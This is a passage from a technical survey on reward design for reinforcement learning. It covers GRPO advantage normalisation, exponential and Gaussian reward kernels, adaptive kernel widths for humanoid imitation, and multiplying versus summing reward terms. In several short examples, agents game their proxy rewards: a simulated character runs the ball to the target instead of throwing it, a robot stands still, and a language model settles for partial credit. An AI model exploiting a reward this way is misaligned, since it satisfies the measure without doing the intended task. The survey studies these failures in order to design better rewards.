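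Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models to reason, normalises within a much smaller set. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Four answers with rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 therefore receive the same advantages as four with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, namely −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. What survives is the relative spacing. The next table treats four of the robot's attempts, with errors of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s, as such a group:

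| Term (σ = 0.5) | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative squared error | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.20 | −1.69 |
| Exponential | 1.58 | 0.11 | −0.65 | −1.03 |
| Gaussian | 1.60 | 0.08 | −0.82 | −0.87 |

The squared error mainly discourages the worst attempt, while the two kernels mainly encourage the best one. Even this difference disappears in a group of two. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so the better attempt gets +1 and the worse one −1 under any kernel.

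Group normalisation can restore the learning signal from a saturated kernel, but not reliably. In a group of their own, the robot's attempts with errors of 1.9 and 2.1 m/s would also get advantages of +1 and −1 if normalisation used the exact standard deviation. However, programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a constant of 0.000001 would already shrink these advantages to about +0.2 and −0.2. If an effort penalty differed by 0.01 between the two attempts, it would determine the signs by itself. Normalisation also enlarges noise. If a reward model's scores fluctuate by 0.01 for irrelevant reasons, a group of equally good answers gets full-sized advantages from those fluctuations.

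Exact ties give no signal under any of these methods. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate how often ties occur when an automatic checker gives each answer 1 or 0. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all n answers in a group get the same reward with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. They applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 44% of the problems would give no gradient with groups of eight. Larger groups would reduce that share. But on 11% of the problems, the model succeeded in all or none of its 64 recorded attempts, and at those success rates more sampling would still give no gradient.

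Bay and Yearick showed that when k of n answers are correct, the GRPO update equals √(k(n − k))/n times a direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an evenly split group produces the largest update. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be squared, and uneven groups would count for even less. Dividing therefore changes the training objective by giving more weight to very hard and very easy problems. For large groups, the same gain in success rate counts 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 0.05 as at 0.5.

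Artificial reward differences don't solve the problem of ties. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds made-up answers with a reward of 0 to a group in which every answer is correct. If the group has eight correct answers, adding one made-up answer gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives each 0.97. According to the paper, this larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance. The correct answers all still have the same advantage, so the model doesn't learn which of them is better.

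### An exponential reward for unlearning

A graded reward can break ties between attempts without misleading the agent if it measures a real difference between them. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) tried such a reward for *unlearning*, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained language model. Their targets were 20 famous people. For each person they compiled a list of forbidden terms, such as the titles of an author's books, and trained Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with GRPO in groups of eight attempts for 1,500 steps.

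The study compared three kinds of reward. The binary reward is 1 if an answer contains no forbidden term and 0 otherwise. The exponential reward is exp(−m/τ), where m counts the forbidden terms in the answer and τ acts as the width. The third reward subtracts a penalty for each forbidden term, with larger penalties for terms more closely related to the person. The penalty weights come from PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a network by their connections. The best version of this reward spread the weights more evenly over the terms.

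The test measured how much of the correct information the model still gave, so lower scores mean better forgetting:

| Reward | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 |
| Binary | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| Exponential, τ = 0.5 | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 |
| PageRank, evened out | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 |

According to the abstract, both new rewards consistently outperform the binary one and reach similar forgetting up to three times faster. But the exponential reward's final scores were slightly worse than the binary reward's on all three tests. The gaps were at most 0.017, while scores varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the fairest reading is a tie. The researchers had also tried six values of τ and picked the best using these same tests, an advantage the binary reward didn't have. The threefold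 speed-up came from the PageRank reward, which at step 500 matched the binary reward's result at step 1,500. None of the rewards noticeably harmed general abilities, but all of them damaged some knowledge about related topics.

Group normalisation probably explains the tie. If all eight answers contain forbidden terms, the binary reward gives eight zeros and no signal, while the exponential reward still favours an answer with one term over an answer with five. If seven answers are clean and the eighth contains one term, the binary rewards are seven 1s and a 0, and the exponential rewards are seven 1s and a 0.135. After normalisation, both give +0.38 to each clean answer and −2.65 to the other. Once all eight answers are clean, neither reward gives any signal. The exponential reward can therefore add information only when the answers with forbidden terms differ in how many they contain, which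 should become rarer as training succeeds.

Zaradoukas and colleagues argue the opposite in an appendix. They claim that the exponential reward keeps a useful variance late in training, when the binary reward loses its variance. The example above shows why this gives no advantage under GRPO. They also predict that training time grows with τ², which would favour the smallest τ. In their experiments, however, τ = 0.1 led to weak forgetting and τ = 0.5 did best, although they measured the final result and not the speed.

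### Exponentiating the whole return

All the exponential terms so far convert an error into a reward at each step, and the agent then maximises the average of the summed rewards. A different operation applies the exponential after the summing, to the return G:

J_β = (1/β) · log E[exp(βG)]

This is the *exponential utility* of the return, also known as the entropic risk measure, which Howard and Matheson introduced into sequential decision problems in 1972. The constant β sets the attitude to risk. Take a choice between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 9:

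| β | Certain 5 | Even chance of 0 or 9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 0.69 |
| close to 0 | 5 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.31 |

At β = 1, exp(9) is so much larger than exp(0) that the good outcome almost entirely determines the gamble's value, and the agent prefers the gamble to the certain 5. At β = −1, the bad outcome dominates, and the agent prefers the certain 5. The preference switches at a β of about 0.05.

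Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, give the expansion for small β as E[G] + (β/2)·Var[G] plus smaller terms. A positive β therefore rewards variation in the return, and a negative β penalises it. The approximation is unreliable for larger β. At β = 1 it gives the gamble a value of 14.6, which is more than the gamble's best outcome.

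A kernel can also make an agent accept risk, as the convex stretches in the previous section did, but only by changing the reward for each error. Once the rewards are fixed, an ordinary agent is indifferent between a steady return and a variable one with the same average, while an agent with exponential utility prefers one of them.

Differentiating J_β gives a policy gradient in which the advantage of an attempt with return G is

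A_β = (1/β) · ( exp(βG)/E[exp(βG)] − 1 )

As β approaches 0, this becomes G − E[G], the ordinary advantage with a baseline. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, substituted it for the advantage in GRPO and left out the division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16 answers with rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives:

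| Correct answers | Advantage | β close to 0 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | correct answer | 0.94 | 2.14 |
| 1 of 16 | each wrong answer | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| 15 of 16 | each correct answer | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 15 of 16 | wrong answer | −0.94 | −0.43 |

A positive β more than doubles the signal from the hard problem and cuts the signal from the easy one by more than half. This changes how strongly each problem affects training, and so which problems the model learns first. With rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy for a single problem stays the same, because the objective J_β rises whenever the chance of a correct answer rises.

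Jiang and colleagues illustrated the benefit with 100 possible actions whose rewards had two peaks, one of 0.6 and one of 1. A policy that started concentrated on the lower peak stayed there when β was below 4 and reached the higher peak when β was 4 or more, though very large values slowed learning. They then trained several language models on mathematics. With exponential utility, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average single-attempt success rate of 21.3%, against 21.4% with GRPO. Its chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was 42.0%, against 37.5% with GRPO. They recommend β = 2 as a compromise. When they compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model problem by problem, the version trained with exponential utility solved some hard problems that the GRPO version never solved, but it made occasional mistakes on problems that the GRPO version solved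 every time.

A negative β suits a robot that may fall. Noorani and colleagues show that J_β then equals the average return in a pessimistic world, where an imaginary opponent makes bad outcomes more likely but is penalized for departing from the true probabilities. An agent trained this way should cope better when the real machine differs from the simulation. In one of their tests, agents learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 and then had to balance poles between 0.2 and 0.8. The ordinary agent did much worse when the length changed, while agents trained with risk sensitivity were more robust.

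The scale of the reward matters here, unlike under group normalisation. A constant added to every return cancels in A_β, but multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the agent's preferences as multiplying β by 10. In the running example the return can approach 100, and exp(100) is too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. Granados and Pacheco trained networks to predict exponentiated returns directly on a pole-balancing task, with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, and found an optimal policy with only one of the four values. All four worked when they trained the networks to predict the logarithm instead and also normalised and limited the updates.

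## Setting the width and tightening it during training

A kernel gives the strongest learning signal when its width is close to the size of the agent's current errors. Those errors shrink as the agent improves, so a fixed width rarely suits all of training. Designers either narrow the kernel during training or combine kernels of different widths.

### The steepest kernel for a given error

For an error x, the exponential kernel exp(−x/σ) has a slope of (1/σ)·exp(−x/σ). A smaller σ raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ = x, so the kernel is steepest when its width equals the error. For an error of 0.1:

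| Width σ | Slope at x = 0.1 | Share of the best slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 25% |

A kernel whose width is off by a factor of two still keeps most of the maximum slope. One ten times too wide keeps a quarter of it, but one ten times too narrow keeps only a thousandth, so it is safer to choose a width that is too large than one that is too small. The Gaussian kernel is also steepest when its width equals the error. For the walking robot with an error of 2 m/s, widening the Gaussian from 0.5 to 2 m/s raises the slope from 0.000002 to 0.37.

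A narrow kernel can greatly delay learning. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed an agent that chooses a single number and receives a Gaussian reward for coming close to a target. The agent learns by a plain policy gradient without normalised advantages. Its learning time depends on the starting distance divided by the effective width √(σ² + 2s²), which includes the exploration noise s. By their formula, getting within a tenth of a width of the target takes 4 times as long from two effective widths away as from one, about 180 times as long from three, and about 100,000 times as long from four. If the reward is the negative squared error instead, the time grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

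If this model includes a penalty for effort, the agent can also settle near zero effort, like the robot that stands still when commanded to move at 2 m/s.

The rule σ = x is less clear when errors vary. Suppose half of the errors are 0.1 and half are 0.9. A width of about 0.1 gives the largest average slope, but the slope at the large errors is only 0.001, too small for the agent to learn much from them. Setting the width to the mean error, 0.5, gives slopes of 1.6 at the small errors and 0.3 at the large ones. The mean is a reasonable compromise because the agent can learn from both.

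### Narrowing on a schedule

The simplest way to reduce σ as the error shrinks is to set a schedule in advance, but this is hard to get right because the designer must guess how fast the agent will learn. *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity* (2020) trained a simulated human arm to reach targets. The reward only penalised time, so the size of the target played the role of σ. The researchers found it very difficult to design a preset schedule for shrinking the target, so they started with a target 60 cm across, tested the policy on 30 episodes after every 10,000 updates, and adjusted the size according to the success rate.

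Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tested a schedule against fixed rewards. A tokamak is a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and their agent controlled the magnets in a simulator. Their kernel gives a reward of 1 for any error up to a value called "good", and the reward falls to 0.1 at a value called "bad". In an easy task, the agent only had to hold the plasma in its starting shape:

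| Reward | Good | Bad | Shape error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.57 cm |
| Narrow | 0 | 0.025 | 0.20 cm |
| Schedule | 0 | 0.1, falling to 0.025 | 0.49 cm |

If the settings are in metres, the baseline stops rewarding improvements once the error falls below 0.5 cm, which is about where its error ended up. The schedule's result is more surprising because it used exactly the same reward as the narrow setting for the last 40% of training, yet its error was more than twice as large.

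Tracey and colleagues suspect that changing the reward during training disrupted the critic, the network that predicts returns. Their algorithm learns from stored experience, and they didn't recalculate the old rewards when the kernel changed, so the critic learned from different rewards for the same states. Exploration noise also usually decreases during training, which leaves the agent less able to adapt to a reward that becomes strict late. They didn't test the two explanations separately.

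In a harder task, the agent had to create two special points in the magnetic field and bring them together. Training with the narrow reward from the start failed, with an average position error of 1.20 cm, compared with 0.67 cm for the baseline. Training first with the baseline reward and then with the narrow one reduced the error to 0.29 cm. The same amount of extra training with the baseline reward reduced it only to 0.54 cm, so much of the improvement came from the narrow reward. The reward changed only once, so the critic had a fixed target within each stage.

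### A width that follows the error

In *KungfuBot*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) tightened the width according to a measurement instead of a timetable. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy kung fu and dance movements, mostly from videos, with a separate policy for each movement. Nine reward terms have the form exp(−x/σ), where x is the error in a quantity such as joint angles or body positions, and each term has its own width σ.

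They treat the choice of σ as two nested optimisation problems. Let x₁, …, x_N be the errors at the N steps of a movement. For a given σ, training should arrive at the errors x* that maximise

Σᵢ exp(−xᵢ/σ) + R(x)

where R(x) stands for everything else that affects the errors, including physics and the other reward terms. The designer then picks the σ that makes the total of those errors, Σᵢ xᵢ*, as small as possible. This mirrors manual tuning, where an engineer tries a width, trains a policy, looks at the errors and tries again. Under further assumptions, Xie and colleagues derive that the best width is the mean error:

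σ* = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ*

This formula can't give σ in advance, since the errors depend on the σ used in training. KungfuBot therefore keeps a running mean x̂ of the recent errors and updates the width at every step:

σ ← min(σ, x̂)

The width σ starts large and shrinks as the errors fall. The stricter reward then reduces the errors further. The minimum ensures that σ never increases.

In eight of the nine terms, x is a squared error, so the true width is √σ and the rule sets it to the root-mean-square error. If positions are in metres, the true width for the head and hands in one punching movement starts at 12 cm and drops to 3.2 cm after 5,000 training steps, 1.9 cm after 50,000 and 1.8 cm after 150,000. Almost all of the tightening therefore happens early.

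### A flaw in the derivation

The appendix to KungfuBot assumes that R(x) is linear, so each error xᵢ contributes exp(−xᵢ/σ) + A·xᵢ for some constant A. It then sets the derivative to zero and treats the solution as the error of the trained policy. But the second derivative, exp(−xᵢ/σ)/σ², is always positive, so the curve is convex and the solution is a minimum.

When σ = 0.5 and A = 0.5, the other terms favour larger errors, as an effort penalty does when sloppy movement takes less effort. The derivative is zero at x = 0.69, but this point is a minimum. The objective is 0.60 there, compared with 1.00 at x = 0 and 1.02 at x = 2, and it keeps rising beyond that. No training method that maximises this objective would settle at 0.69. The appendix also assumes that the inner problem has a unique solution, which fails here because the objective has no maximum.

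The point at 0.69 is useful as a tipping point. Below it, the kernel's slope is larger than A, so learning drives the error towards zero. Above it, the other terms outweigh the kernel and the error grows. The best σ should therefore make this tipping point as large as possible. The tipping point is at x = −σ·ln(Aσ), which is largest when σ = x. For A = 0.5, the best σ is 0.74, and learning then drives any error below 0.74 towards zero. The same slope argument supports KungfuBot's rule without the faulty derivation.

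A different R(x) would also fix the result for a single error. If each further gain in precision lowers R by more than the last, R curves downwards. When it curves strongly enough, the solution is a true maximum, and the error is smallest at σ = x. With several different errors, the best σ becomes a weighted mean of them rather than the plain mean.

### Adaptive against fixed widths

Xie and colleagues compared their rule with four fixed sets of widths on four movements, training each combination three times. "Coarse" uses the adaptive method's starting widths. "Upper" and "lower" roughly correspond to the largest and smallest widths that the adaptive method reached. The table gives the average error in the position of the robot's body parts, in millimetres:

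| Widths | Jabs punch | Charleston dance | Roundhouse kick | Bruce Lee's pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 44 | 95 | 53 | 196 |
| Coarse | 64 | 119 | 77 | 239 |
| Medium | 51 | 84 | 63 | 470 |
| Upper | 46 | 87 | 55 | 251 |
| Lower | 49 | 359 | 70 | 158 |

The adaptive widths came first on two movements, but led "upper" by only 1 to 2 mm. Their main advantage was consistency, since they were never more than 24% worse than the best setting, while every fixed set was at least 50% worse on some movement. The comparison with "coarse" best isolates the effect of tightening, and the adaptive widths had 18% to 32% less error there. The comparison also favors the fixed settings somewhat, because a designer wouldn't know the two bounds without running the adaptive method first.

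The "lower" widths failed on the Charleston, which fits the slope argument. Their σ for body position is 0.0003, whereas the adaptive σ settled at 0.0023. At an error of 0.0023, the narrow kernel gives less than a thousandth of its maximum reward. But the adaptive σ for Bruce Lee's pose settled at a similar 0.0025, and there the "lower" widths did best. Perhaps a few moments of large error raise the mean in that movement, so a narrower kernel suits the rest, as in the example with errors of 0.1 and 0.9. The widths of the other terms also differ, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

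KungfuBot's main comparison shows a much larger gap. On the easy movements, its average error was 53 mm, against 234 mm for OmniH2O, an earlier humanoid controller that also uses exponential rewards but with fixed widths. On the hard movements, the errors were 290 and 446 mm, and KungfuBot's results varied widely between runs. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to the adaptive widths, but the two systems also differ in other ways. For example, OmniH2O first trains a teacher policy with extra information and then a student that copies it, while KungfuBot trains one policy directly. On the jabs punch, one of the easy movements, KungfuBot's error was only 64 mm even with its coarsest fixed widths, so the widths probably account for only a small part of the gap.

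### Separate widths for each movement

One policy that learns many movements has many typical errors at once. A width that matches its errors in walking will be too narrow for a spinning kick. Pan, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Agility Meets Stability*, trained a single G1 policy on more than 8,000 recorded human movements and 10,000 computer-generated balancing poses. They keep a separate set of widths for each movement, with a different σ for different body parts, and update each by

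σ_new = (1 − α)·σ + α·x

where x is the current error and α sets how quickly the width responds. Without KungfuBot's minimum, the width can grow again when the error does.

When they changed only the widths, from fixed to adaptive, the average position error fell by 32%, from 79.8 to 54.1 mm. The error relative to the robot's own trunk fell by only 15%, from 34.1 to 29.0 mm, so much of the gain came from the robot staying closer to its intended position. Their system also practises difficult movements more often, but removing that feature raised the average position error only to 57.7 mm. This is stronger evidence for adaptive widths than KungfuBot's comparison with OmniH2O, because the rest of the system stayed the same. The size of the benefit still depends on how well the researchers chose the fixed widths.

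### What a moving width can break

Changing σ during training changes the proxy reward while the agent is learning it. If a robot's error stays at 0.1 while σ falls from 1 to 0.1, its reward per step drops from 0.90 to 0.37. With γ = 0.99, its long-run return drops from about 90 to 37, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The critic then overestimates returns until it adjusts. PPO discards its data after each update, so it avoids the stale rewards that Tracey and colleagues describe, but its critic still has to relearn the returns.

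With an adaptive width, the reward also stops measuring progress. Whenever σ equals the error, the exponential kernel gives a reward of 0.37, whether the error is a metre or a millimetre. A training curve can therefore look flat while the robot improves or, under the update in *Agility Meets Stability*, while it slowly gets worse. Designers need to plot the errors directly to see which is happening.

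KungfuBot's minimum keeps σ from widening again, but it can leave the agent with almost no signal if errors grow. Suppose σ matched the old value of x. Because x is usually a squared error, a physical error that grows to 3.2 times its old size makes x ten times as large as σ. The reward then falls to 0.00005, and its slope is about a thousandth of what a kernel matched to the new error would provide. KungfuBot's training could cause such growth, since it gradually raises the weight on penalties for rough or strained movement from 0.1 to 1. But it also ends episodes when the robot strays too far from the reference movement, which limits how large the errors can get.

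The starting width matters too, because σ can only fall. For body rotation in the jabs punch, σ started at 0.1 and finished at 0.0998. Under the update rule, this means the running mean error never dropped below 0.0998, so it may have been well above σ for much of the training. A larger starting value would have let σ shrink to a suitable width. A brief chance dip in the running mean would also narrow the kernel permanently.

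### Wide and narrow terms together

A designer can avoid a moving objective by using a wide and a narrow term at the same time. In the running example, let half of the tracking reward come from a Gaussian kernel with σ = 2 m/s and half from one with σ = 0.2 m/s. The slopes are:

| Kernel | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 0.000002 |
| σ = 2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
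| σ = 0.2 | 3.89 | 0.05 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Half of each | 1.97 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The combination is steeper than the original kernel far from the target and close to it, but shallower in between. It also reduces both of the robot's earlier problems. Under a command of 2 m/s, shuffling forward at 0.1 m/s now raises the tracking reward by 0.019 instead of less than a millionth. Under a command of 0.25 m/s, standing still earns 0.60, down from 0.78 and now below the 0.70 for walking. Standing still remains the better choice for commands below about 0.19 m/s.

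NVIDIA's official material for Isaac Lab uses this idea to train robot arms to reach a target. In the tutorial *Custom Reward Functions*, the wide term is a penalty proportional to the distance d, so it never saturates. The narrow term is 1 − tanh(d/w), a bounded kernel with a pointed peak much like the exponential's. *Evaluating the Results* sets w to 0.1 metres and the narrow term's weight to 0.1. The weighted slope is then 1 per metre at the target and about 0.01 per metre at 30 cm, so the narrow term matters only for the final approach.

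According to the tutorial, the narrow term speeds up convergence because its gradient near zero error is larger than a linear term's. Whether the gradient is larger depends on the weights, and with these settings a linear penalty with a weight of 1 would be just as steep at the target.

For industrial arms, Isaac Lab's *Training a Reach Policy for Real Robot Deployment* goes further by combining a linear penalty with an exponential term "for fine precision" that has three coefficients (50, 300 and 5,000). If these multiply a distance in metres inside the exponential, the widths are 2 cm, 3.3 mm and 0.2 mm. When one width no longer gives the arm a useful signal, the arm can then learn from the next. Neither NVIDIA nor Isaac Lab reports a comparison with a single kernel or an adaptive one.

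Some controllers that copy human movement still use fixed widths. *Heracles* (2026), a controller for the same G1 humanoid, gives each of its eight tracked quantities a Gaussian kernel with a constant width. It adapts the training data instead, so that the robot practises more often on the parts it tracks badly.

Another option is to bring the errors into the kernel's range. Sood, Nakhwa and colleagues (2025) did this in *APEX* (a different paper from the *APEX* on climbing humanoids), for a four-legged robot that copies animal gaits. Early in training, they add a torque that pulls each joint towards the recorded movement, then gradually fade it out. The untrained robot therefore starts with small errors, where even a narrow kernel gives a useful signal. Together with separate critics for style and task, this kept training stable when they changed σ by up to a factor of ten, while a standard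 method with fixed widths fluctuated strongly. Their kernel is exp(−e²/σ), so a tenfold change in σ changes the true width by a factor of 3.2.

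## Combining several terms

Most rewards have terms for several errors, such as errors in speed, turning rate and body height. The designer combines these terms into one number, usually as a weighted sum and sometimes as a product. The choice matters most when one error is large and the others are small.

### Adding and multiplying

Take two Gaussian kernels, one for forward speed and one for turning rate. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two errors, each in units of its own width. Then:

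average = ½·exp(−u₁²) + ½·exp(−u₂²)

product = exp(−u₁²) · exp(−u₂²) = exp(−(u₁² + u₂²))

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is a single exponential of the summed errors. Three robots show the difference:

| Speed error | Turning error | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| half a width | half a width | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| one width | one width | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| none | three widths | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

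When the speed and turning rewards are averaged, a robot that tracks speed well but doesn't turn can earn more than one that is mediocre at both. When they are multiplied, it earns almost nothing. But the product also barely rewards improvement in one term while the error in the other is large. If a robot with a turning error of three widths reduces its speed error from one width to zero, the average rises by 0.32 and the product by less than 0.0001.

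When terms are added, a term's weight limits how much reward the agent can lose by ignoring that term. In a product, a term's importance depends on the width of its kernel, because a constant factor only rescales the whole reward. Halving the width of a Gaussian kernel quadruples that error's contribution to the exponent.

### Rewards for copying movements

*DeepMimic*, which trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements, uses a sum. *DeepMimic* (2018) gives the imitation reward as

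0.65·(pose) + 0.10·(joint velocities) + 0.15·(hands and feet) + 0.10·(centre of mass)

Each term is a Gaussian kernel of a sum of squared errors. The pose term, for example, is exp(−2·Σd²), where d is the angle by which a joint is off, in radians. The effects of errors within a term therefore multiply, while the terms themselves are added. If all twelve joints of the humanoid are off by 0.1 radians, the pose term is 0.79. If one joint is off by 1.5 radians, the pose term is only 0.01 even when the rest are perfect, so improving the other joints can hardly raise it. The other three terms can still contribute up to 35% of the maximum reward. A character that completely ignores joint velocities loses at most 10% of the maximum.

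Some characters also had a task, such as kicking a target or throwing a ball at one. Their reward was 0.7 times the imitation reward plus 0.3 times a task reward. Success rates over 100 trials were:

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

The character trained only on the throwing task had the highest success rate, but it ran at the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it. Adding the imitation reward lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points but produced the intended behaviour.

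*RL + Model-based Control* (Kang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies its reward terms. Its four-legged robots copy movements that an optimiser computes from a simplified physical model. The reward has seven Gaussian kernels, four for imitation (body height, velocity, turning rate and foot positions) and three for smooth actions, feet that don't slip and a level body. If every error is half its kernel's width, the reward is 0.17, compared with 0.78 if the kernels were averaged. The width for body height is 0.05, so if heights are in metres, a body 10 cm too low multiplies the entire reward by 0.02.

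A reward this strict would give an untrained robot little to learn from if it started far from the reference. Kang and colleagues start each episode in a pose taken from the reference movement and end it if the robot collapses, which keeps much of the early experience in the range where the product gives a useful learning signal. They used the same reward for two robots of different sizes without retuning it, but didn't compare it with a sum.

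### Does multiplying help?

*How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020), on drone flight controllers, does make that comparison. It favors multiplying because a sum lets good scores on some objectives compensate for a bad score on another. It scales each term to lie between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean, the K-th root of the product of K terms, which keeps the reward from shrinking as the designer adds terms. For example, sixteen terms of 0.8 have a product of 0.03 but a geometric mean of 0.8. For Gaussian kernels, however, taking the root only multiplies every width by √K, so one very large error can still keep the reward near zero and make changes in the other errors hard to detect.

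The drone controllers also had new inputs and training commands, so their good performance is weak evidence of the effect of multiplication alone. A better test used three algorithms on each of four standard simulated tasks. In 19 of 24 comparisons, scores varied less between runs for agents trained on the product than for those trained on the sum. On a pendulum-balancing task, some agents trained on the sum ignored the speed and torque terms, while those trained on the product always satisfied them.

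Acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing upright, gives the fairest comparison of the four tasks because the product and the sum used the same unweighted terms. Agents trained on the product scored 11% to 44% higher, even when measured by the sum. Results on the other tasks were less favourable. On a simulated four-legged "ant", soft actor-critic failed with the product, but it also failed with the rescaled progress term alone, so the rescaling probably caused the failure.

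A product can also make the agent work on its terms in order. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated quadruped with an arm to place its gripper at a given position and angle, up to 2.5 metres away, under lunar gravity. Their task reward is

(position kernel) × (orientation kernel) × (body-distance term)

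The body-distance term rises as the robot walks closer to the target and stays at 1 once the target is within easy reach. The robot can then increase its reward only by moving the gripper more precisely. It therefore walks before it reaches, without an explicit rule for when to switch.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues explain that the body-distance term provides nearly all of the gradient at long range, because the other two kernels are tiny there. But the terms are multiplied together, so the tiny kernels shrink its gradient too. If the other two multiply to 0.01, doubling the body-distance term from 0.2 to 0.4 adds only 0.002 to the reward. The design therefore also relies on kernel widths that grow in steps with the current error. These steps can lower the reward as the gripper gets closer. If the width fell from 0.5 to 0.1 metres as the error dropped below 0.2 metres, the position kernel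 would fall from 0.67 to 0.14. The trained robot still reached average errors of 3.2 cm and 6.8 degrees, so such drops didn't prevent learning.

When reward terms are multiplied, a negative term can reverse the effect of the others. The lunar robot's training method multiplies the total reward by a factor below 1 when the robot breaks a safety limit. If the total were −2, a factor of 0.5 would raise it to −1, rewarding the violation. The team avoids this by writing every penalty as a positive reward for good behaviour.

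### One large error among sixteen

Language models can face dozens of requirements at once. In *Internalizing Geometric Law*, Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to construct geometric figures. The model reads a description, such as a pentagon with an inscribed circle, and writes a Python program that outputs exact coordinates. The software PyGeoX then computes a residual r for each constraint, such as the distance between a point and the line it should lie on. An answer is correct if the sum of the squared residuals (SSE) is below 0.001.

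Suppose a figure has 16 constraints, with one residual of 5, one of 0.3 and fourteen of zero. The next table compares a single exponential of the summed errors with an average of separate exponential terms:

| Improvement | Change in exp(−SSE/10) | Change in the average of exp(−r/0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 becomes 0 | 0.0007 | 0.06 |
| 5 becomes 4 | 0.12 | effectively 0 |
| 5 becomes 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

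Repairing the small residual barely changes the summed version's reward. Cabral and colleagues call this outlier gradient masking. Normalising advantages would undo the masking if every attempt in a group had the same large residual, but that is unlikely. An attempt that reduced the residual of 5 to 4.9 would gain more than ten times as much as one that repaired the residual of 0.3. Separate terms have the opposite weakness, because improving the worst constraint adds no reward until that constraint is nearly satisfied.

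The team computed both rewards for 3,893 partially correct answers. With the summed error, 60% of the rewards were below 0.1 and 21% were above 0.9. With separate terms, 97% were between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Partial credit and collapsed figures

The training reward has three parts:

R = 6·(average of exp(−r/0.1)) + 4·(1 if correct) − (number of degenerate parts, at most 4)

Cabral and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on about 10,000 problems of medium difficulty, with eight attempts per problem. They repeated the training with simpler rewards and tested each model on 100 new problems per difficulty level, and on 86 problems adapted from a school geometry benchmark. The table shows the share of problems solved:

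| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | School |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Success only | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Exponential terms only | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Summed error only | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Exponential terms, bonus and penalty | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Summed error, bonus and penalty | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Training on the exponential terms alone halved the success rate on hard problems compared with no training. Cabral and colleagues attribute this to a plateau of partial credit. A figure that meets 14 of 16 constraints exactly and misses the other two badly is wrong, but it earns 5.25 of the 6 points for partial credit. A figure with every residual at 0.01 is also wrong and earns 5.4.

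The plateau can even discourage exact methods. Suppose the model can choose between a safe approach that always earns 5.25 and a risky one that either solves the problem completely or earns 2. Without the success bonus, a complete solution earns 6, so the risky approach has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 81% of the time. The bonus raises the reward for a complete solution to 10, which lowers that threshold to 41%.

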